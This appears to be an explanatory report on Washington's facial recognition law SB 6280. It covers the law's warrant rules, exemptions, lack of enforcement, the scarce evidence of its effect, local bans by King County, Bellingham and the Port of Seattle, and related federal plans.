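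The definition of ongoing surveillance excludes a single recognition if police do not try to track the person afterwards. But the separate rule on real-time identification appears to bar even one live match without a warrant, a court order or an emergency, as the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) pointed out. This is stricter than the bill the ACLU's coalition had criticised in February 2020 for allowing police to scan a crowd. A camera used to find one suspect still has to analyse the faces of other people who walk past, and the statute leaves judges to work out how a warrant should protect them.

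Persistent tracking covers cameras that follow a face without identifying the person. It begins once the system keeps the facial template for more than 48 hours, or once someone links the data to other information that makes the person identifiable. The law does not cover ordinary street cameras without facial recognition.

If the camera overlooked a protest, the department could not, even with a warrant, use facial recognition to target people for attending a lawful event or to create a record of anyone's exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech.

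Each January, judges must also report to the state's court administrator on any surveillance warrants they denied in the previous year and any they had issued that expired in that year. The report includes the outcome, the length of the surveillance and any extensions, the officer and agency that applied, the person who authorised the application, and the kinds of public places involved. Washington Courts' *How and when do I file the Facial Recognition Report with AOC* gives judges a template and an address for these reports. The reports omit emergency searches unless police also sought a warrant. They also omit court orders for missing or deceased people, because the reporting rule mentions only warrants.

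The main duties apply to the two searches as follows:

| Duty | Burglary photo | Live street camera |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, accountability report and consultation | Yes | Yes, with an updated report for the new purpose |
| Warrant, court order or emergency | Normally no | Yes, even for one identification |
| Human review and operational testing | Yes, if the search contributes to a decision such as an arrest | Yes, on the same condition |
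| Vendor access for independent testers | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training and records | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence besides the match for probable cause | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure to a defendant | Yes | Yes |
| January reports | No | Yes, if the department applies for a warrant |

### Exemptions

The law does not apply to private companies, and it excludes or exempts several government uses:

- **Unlocking devices:** An employee can use their face to unlock a work phone or computer.
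- **Redaction:** Police can use software to blur faces in a recording before releasing it, as long as the process doesn't produce or keep biometric data or surveillance information.
- **Driver's licences:** The Department of Licensing can keep using its matching system for licences and identity cards.
- **Federal requirements:** The law exempts agencies that must use a specific system under a federal regulation or order, or that work with a federal agency to fulfil a congressional mandate.
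- **Travel:** It also exempts agencies that work with a federal agency to verify travellers' identities at an airport or seaport.

Agencies that rely on the federal or travel exemptions must still report each exempt use to their legislative authority. Read literally, these exemptions cover the whole agency, not just the system that qualifies. A port that helps federal officers check passengers could argue that it may use facial recognition elsewhere without following the law. A court would probably reject that argument, since the duty to report each exempt use suggests that legislators had particular systems in mind.

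Systems under contract on 1 July 2021 received a narrower exemption. Agencies did not have to produce an accountability report for them until they renewed or extended the contract. The text exempts these systems only from the section on notices and accountability reports, although the Security Industry Association described them as exempt from the law's mandates in general. The rules on warrants, human review, testing and training applied from the first day.

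### Enforcement

The law contains no fines and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. If the police department skipped its community meetings or ignored the 90-day wait, the statute would impose no penalty. The law requires records that an auditor could use, but it does not appoint an auditor. Negotiators also removed the right to sue that was in the House version of the bill.

Catalyst said it was unclear what would happen if a city ignored the law or reported a high error rate. It also warned that cities and counties could face civil suits, but a person suing over a false match would probably have to rely on another law, such as constitutional protection against unlawful arrest. A criminal defendant could ask the judge to exclude evidence from an illegal search, but the facial recognition law does not itself require judges to do so, and exclusion would not help someone who was never charged.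 The city council could use its ordinary control over the budget to refuse to fund the system.

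## Have the safeguards limited how agencies use facial recognition?

There is little public evidence that SB 6280 has changed how Washington agencies use facial recognition. By July 2023, the state courts' central office had received no reports of surveillance warrants, according to *Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech* (Block, 2023). A limited search found no completed accountability reports, court rulings or audits under the law. King County, Bellingham and the Port of Seattle set firmer limits in 2021 by adopting their own bans.

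### Searches of still photos

The warrant requirement, the law's strictest rule, does not cover the most common police use of facial recognition. Route Fifty's *Unchecked Power?*, a July 2020 commentary, pointed out that most searches that lead to investigations and arrests involve neither live identification nor tracking. It cited Baltimore County, Maryland, where police reportedly searched social media photos of protesters in 2015. According to a technology company's case study, officers looked for people with unrelated outstanding warrants and picked them out of the crowd for arrest. The police later denied having the technology.

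Washington's law bars agencies from applying facial recognition to people because they took part in a lawful event, so searching every face at a peaceful march would probably be illegal. The commentary therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that nothing in the law would stop police from using facial recognition on protesters. But police could say they were looking for people with outstanding warrants, not for protesters, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

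The law lets agencies identify people in real time only with a warrant or court order, or in an emergency. The ACLU of Washington's objection that agencies could scan whole crowds at stadiums, places of worship or street corners "without any restrictions" was therefore wrong about live cameras, but it was closer to the truth about recordings. Police could wait a day and then try to identify each person in the video once, as long as they did not track anyone afterwards and had an accountability report that covered this use.

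Legislators could have restricted photo searches without requiring a warrant for each one. Seattle police launched a system in 2014 that compared images with booking photos from three counties. According to The Perpetual Line-Up, a study of police facial recognition, the department's manual required reasonable suspicion before a search and did not allow searches for bystanders or witnesses. SB 6280 sets no minimum level of suspicion for a photo search.

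### Wrongful arrests

The law prevents police from arresting someone based solely on a facial recognition match. *Facial Recognition Technology and Wrongful Arrests in the Digital Policing Era* (2025), an essay in the Washington Law Review's online edition, argued that legislatures must limit police use of the technology, especially where officers rely entirely on the software's identification. It warned that errors affect women and people of colour most, and proposed new legislation for Washington.

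Police need other evidence besides a facial recognition match, but the law does not require that evidence to be independent of the match, a weakness that new legislation could address. If detectives put the matched person's photo in a line-up, a witness to a burglary may pick him because he looks like the burglar, which is also why the software matched him. Detectives would then have two pieces of evidence that rest on the same resemblance.

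Some critics say better rules on evidence would not be enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that facial recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

### Human review

The ACLU of Washington argued that human review is a weak safeguard because people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgment, a habit known as automation bias. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human reviewers of AI decisions at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that human oversight is important but guarantees nothing by itself. How well reviewers catch a machine's mistakes depends heavily on their training and time. Washington's law requires training but does not set a minimum time for review.

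False matches are also hard to spot by eye, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect. In the earlier example, a search of 100,000 booking photos could leave a reviewer with about 100 lookalikes to rule out. Checking where each person was at the time of the burglary would help more than looking at the photos again, but the law does not require it.

Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that the rule would be more useful if reviewers had to follow set guidelines. He suggested basing them on the standards of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which cover image comparison and training.

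Even an imperfect human review is better than a fully automatic decision, unless the reviewer only makes the machine's answer seem more authoritative. Neither De-Arteaga nor Spivack gave Quartz a figure for how often reviewers catch false matches, and the law does not require agencies to count how many their reviewers catch or miss.

### Housing, health care and benefits

The ACLU of Washington also objected that agencies could use facial recognition to deny people housing, health care, food or water, as long as a person reviewed the decision. The law's text does allow this. De-Arteaga thought human review did not address the main problem, which is that a facial image is an unjustified basis for many decisions.

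Her criticism is weaker if an agency uses the software only to check who is applying. The law's definition of a facial recognition service covers identification, verification and tracking, so an agency could not cite the law as permission to judge from someone's face whether they deserved a flat. But an applicant can still lose a benefit because of an identity check.

In 2022 the state's Employment Security Department planned to use ID.me, which verifies identities online partly by comparing faces, to check people applying for benefits. According to Biometric Update's *ID.me picks up Washington employment benefits contract amid heightened scrutiny*, the department ran a pilot in 2021, after officials counted $1.6 million in fraudulent claims from March and April 2020. A false match could let an impostor collect someone else's benefits, and a missed match could lock out the real applicant.

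The law deals better with false matches than with missed matches. An accountability report must give the system's rate of false matches, but the law does not expressly require the rate of missed matches, although its clause on independently measured "error rates" above 1% may cover them. The law's list of important decisions also does not name unemployment benefits, though a court could treat them as access to basic necessities.

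### The case for the law

SB 6280, which Brad Smith of Microsoft called a breakthrough, added protections that Washington lacked. *The good, the bad, and the regulated* (2023), a slide deck from the state privacy office, describes a separate law that requires agencies to get a person's consent before obtaining biometric identifiers, such as a scan of face geometry, unless another law authorises it. That law does not cover information derived from photographs, so it would not have restricted a search of booking photos. SB 6280 gave defendants a right to know about such a search and stopped police from searching with a sketch.

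Supporters also expected testing and publicity to push vendors to reduce bias. This could work, since a vendor with poor results must make and carry out a plan to fix them, and competitors with better results could advertise them. But the law does not require anyone to run the tests, and publicity depends on agencies filing reports that people can find.

### Notices and reports

The ACLU of Washington complained that if agencies ignored the law, "nothing will happen to them". The codified text supports this, since it has no penalty or designated enforcer. Voters, journalists and councils can still use the public reports to put pressure on an agency, but each local agency files with its own council or board, and the law does not create a statewide list. A resident who wanted to know which police departments used facial recognition would have to search many local websites.

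Washington agencies have disclosed more about other surveillance technology. In July 2026 the Washington State Office of the Attorney General began listing police departments on a public register of automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the number plates of passing cars. The register links to each agency's policy, but the office has not verified what the agencies certified. According to Block, a 2018 transparency law has led Seattle to publish a list of 26 surveillance technologies and a report of more than 350 pages on police plate readers.

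On 28 August 2023 William Kehoe, the director of the state technology agency WaTech, took the first step under SB 6280 by issuing a notice of intent. In *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, Kehoe (2023) wrote that WaTech was exploring new ways for residents to log in to state services, which might include optional checks of a person's face or voice. WaTech hoped to reduce fraud and make services easier to use. It had already discussed the risks, such as bias, with the state's Office of Equity and Department of Services for the Blind.

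The notice is a short letter that doesn't identify a product or vendor or give an error rate. The law requires an agency to state only its purpose at this stage, and WaTech had not yet decided whether to use facial recognition. Kehoe promised that WaTech would follow the law's rules on accountability reports and public consultation if it did. The letter shows that at least one agency considered the law early in a project, but it gave the public little to assess.

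### Surveillance warrants

By the time Block's article appeared in July 2023, two January deadlines for judges' reports had passed, and the Administrative Office of the Courts had received no reports. Block also asked courts in King, Pierce and Spokane counties for any warrants for ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking. The King and Spokane courts could not search for warrants of this type. A Pierce County clerk looked through a batch of warrants and found none that involved facial recognition.

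Gary Ernsdorff, a supervising attorney in the King County Prosecutor's Office, knew of no such warrants and was confident that he would have heard of any. He added that a court would probably seal such a warrant to avoid alerting the suspect. Judges also report a warrant only after they deny it or it expires, so active warrants would not have appeared in their reports. Still, police had most likely sought few or none. The warrant rule may have discouraged live surveillance, or police may have had little interest in it and kept to photo searches.

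Spokane County is the best example of restraint. In May 2023 its commissioners unanimously approved spending $150,000 on video analysis software for the sheriff's office. The manufacturer, BriefCam, advertises facial recognition, but deputies said they had asked for that feature to be disabled. Commissioner Chris Jordan told his colleagues that the office would not use it under the contract. Block did not report whether SB 6280 influenced the decision. The software can still search days of footage in minutes using descriptive keywords, and SB 6280 does not restrict such searches unless the software analyses facial features.

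### Systems that agencies already had

An agency can use facial recognition while it writes its accountability report only if the system was already under contract on 1 July 2021, because those systems are exempt from the report until renewal. The ACLU of Washington was wrong to suggest that any agency could do this.

This exemption may partly explain why there are so few reports. Police in Auburn, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond had experimented with facial recognition since at least 2016, according to emails that the ACLU published, but Block could not establish whether they still used it. Police in Pierce County had used software from the company Idemia since 2008 for $6,500 a year, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Pierce County Police Department*. The county's first accountability report would have been due by mid-2022 if it renewed that contract every year, but it could have waited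 if it had signed for a longer period, because the law sets no final date for older systems.

After a police accountability investigation, two Seattle City Council members proposed treating facial recognition as a surveillance technology. The council said this would bring it under the city's surveillance ordinance, which has its own review process.

### Local bans

SB 6280 contains no clause that overrides stricter local rules, and three local governments soon went further:

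| | Who must comply | What the ban covers | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County | County offices and departments, including the sheriff | Acquiring or using facial recognition, or obtaining results from someone else's system | Duties under a federal law on missing children |
| Bellingham | The city and its officials | Facial recognition and predictive policing | Results the city receives without asking, if it logs and publishes the fact |
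| Port of Seattle | The Port and private businesses at its facilities | Real-time police and security use, and identifying people without their awareness and active participation | Voluntary uses by travellers, such as checking a bag |

King County's council passed its ban 9–0 on 1 June 2021, according to Kent Reporter's *King County Council approves facial recognition technology ban*. Council staff had described it as a ban for administrative offices and executive departments (Bowman, 2021, *Revised Staff Report*), so city police departments in the county can still use the technology. But the ban includes a right to sue, according to Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff, country offices*. The House had tried and failed to include such a right in SB 6280.

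Bellingham's voters approved the city's facial recognition ban in 2021. If the city receives facial recognition results it did not request, it must publish that fact within 30 days or in the agenda for the next regular council meeting.

The Port of Seattle followed the sequence the ACLU had wanted statewide. It paused new uses in December 2019, consulted for 18 months, and then decided which uses to allow. An outside advisory group took part, almost certainly the one on which Hutson represented the university. Port of Seattle's *Port Permanently Bans Facial Recognition, Other Biometrics for Law Enforcement* (2021) announced the ban on 13 July. The ban also applies when Port police work with a federal agency, but federal law limits the Port's power over airlines and federal border checks.

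The Port has had trouble with transparency too. Port of Seattle's *How do I know that facial recognition is being used properly* promised a yearly accountability report, with the first due in December 2021. In April 2026 the page still told visitors to check back for it, though the Port may have published it elsewhere. The Port promised the report under its own policy, since SB 6280 exempts traveller checks run jointly with federal agencies. In April 2022 The Identity Project (2022), a civil liberties group, complained that the Port and US Customs and Border Protection had failed to tell travellers that the new international arrivals hall collected images of their faces.

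Most businesses outside the Port face no comparable ban. But according to the state privacy office's slides, the My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent for biometric data and lets people sue. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) described a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who enters. It called the technology "virtually unregulated" in Washington, which is a little too strong given that law.

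### Later bills

Attempts to tighten the state law have failed. In 2021 legislators considered but did not enact SB 5104, a five-year moratorium on facial recognition, and SB 5116, which would have limited automated decisions by government. The 2026 bill on tracking students, SB 5956, got further, passing the Senate, but did not become law.

### Influence on other states

After SB 6280 was introduced in January 2020, legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota considered similar bills. Quartz found nearly identical wording on human review in all of them, and reported that Microsoft had lobbied for them. Spivack saw the resemblance as evidence of the industry's influence. The timing supports him, because Washington's law did not take effect until July 2021, so the other states had not yet seen whether it worked.

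### A federal plan for local police

A federal programme could also weaken Washington's safeguards. *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, June 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security planned to give facial recognition technology to local police. This would expand surveillance by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

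SB 6280 exempts agencies that partner with a federal agency "to fulfill a congressional mandate". A police department that joined the programme could argue that enforcing federal immigration law is such a mandate. Opponents could reply that Congress has not required local police to use the technology, and that another Washington law bars officers from stopping people solely for immigration enforcement. If a court agreed that the exemption applied, the department would not need a warrant under SB 6280 to identify people in the street, but it would still have to report its use of the technology to its city council.
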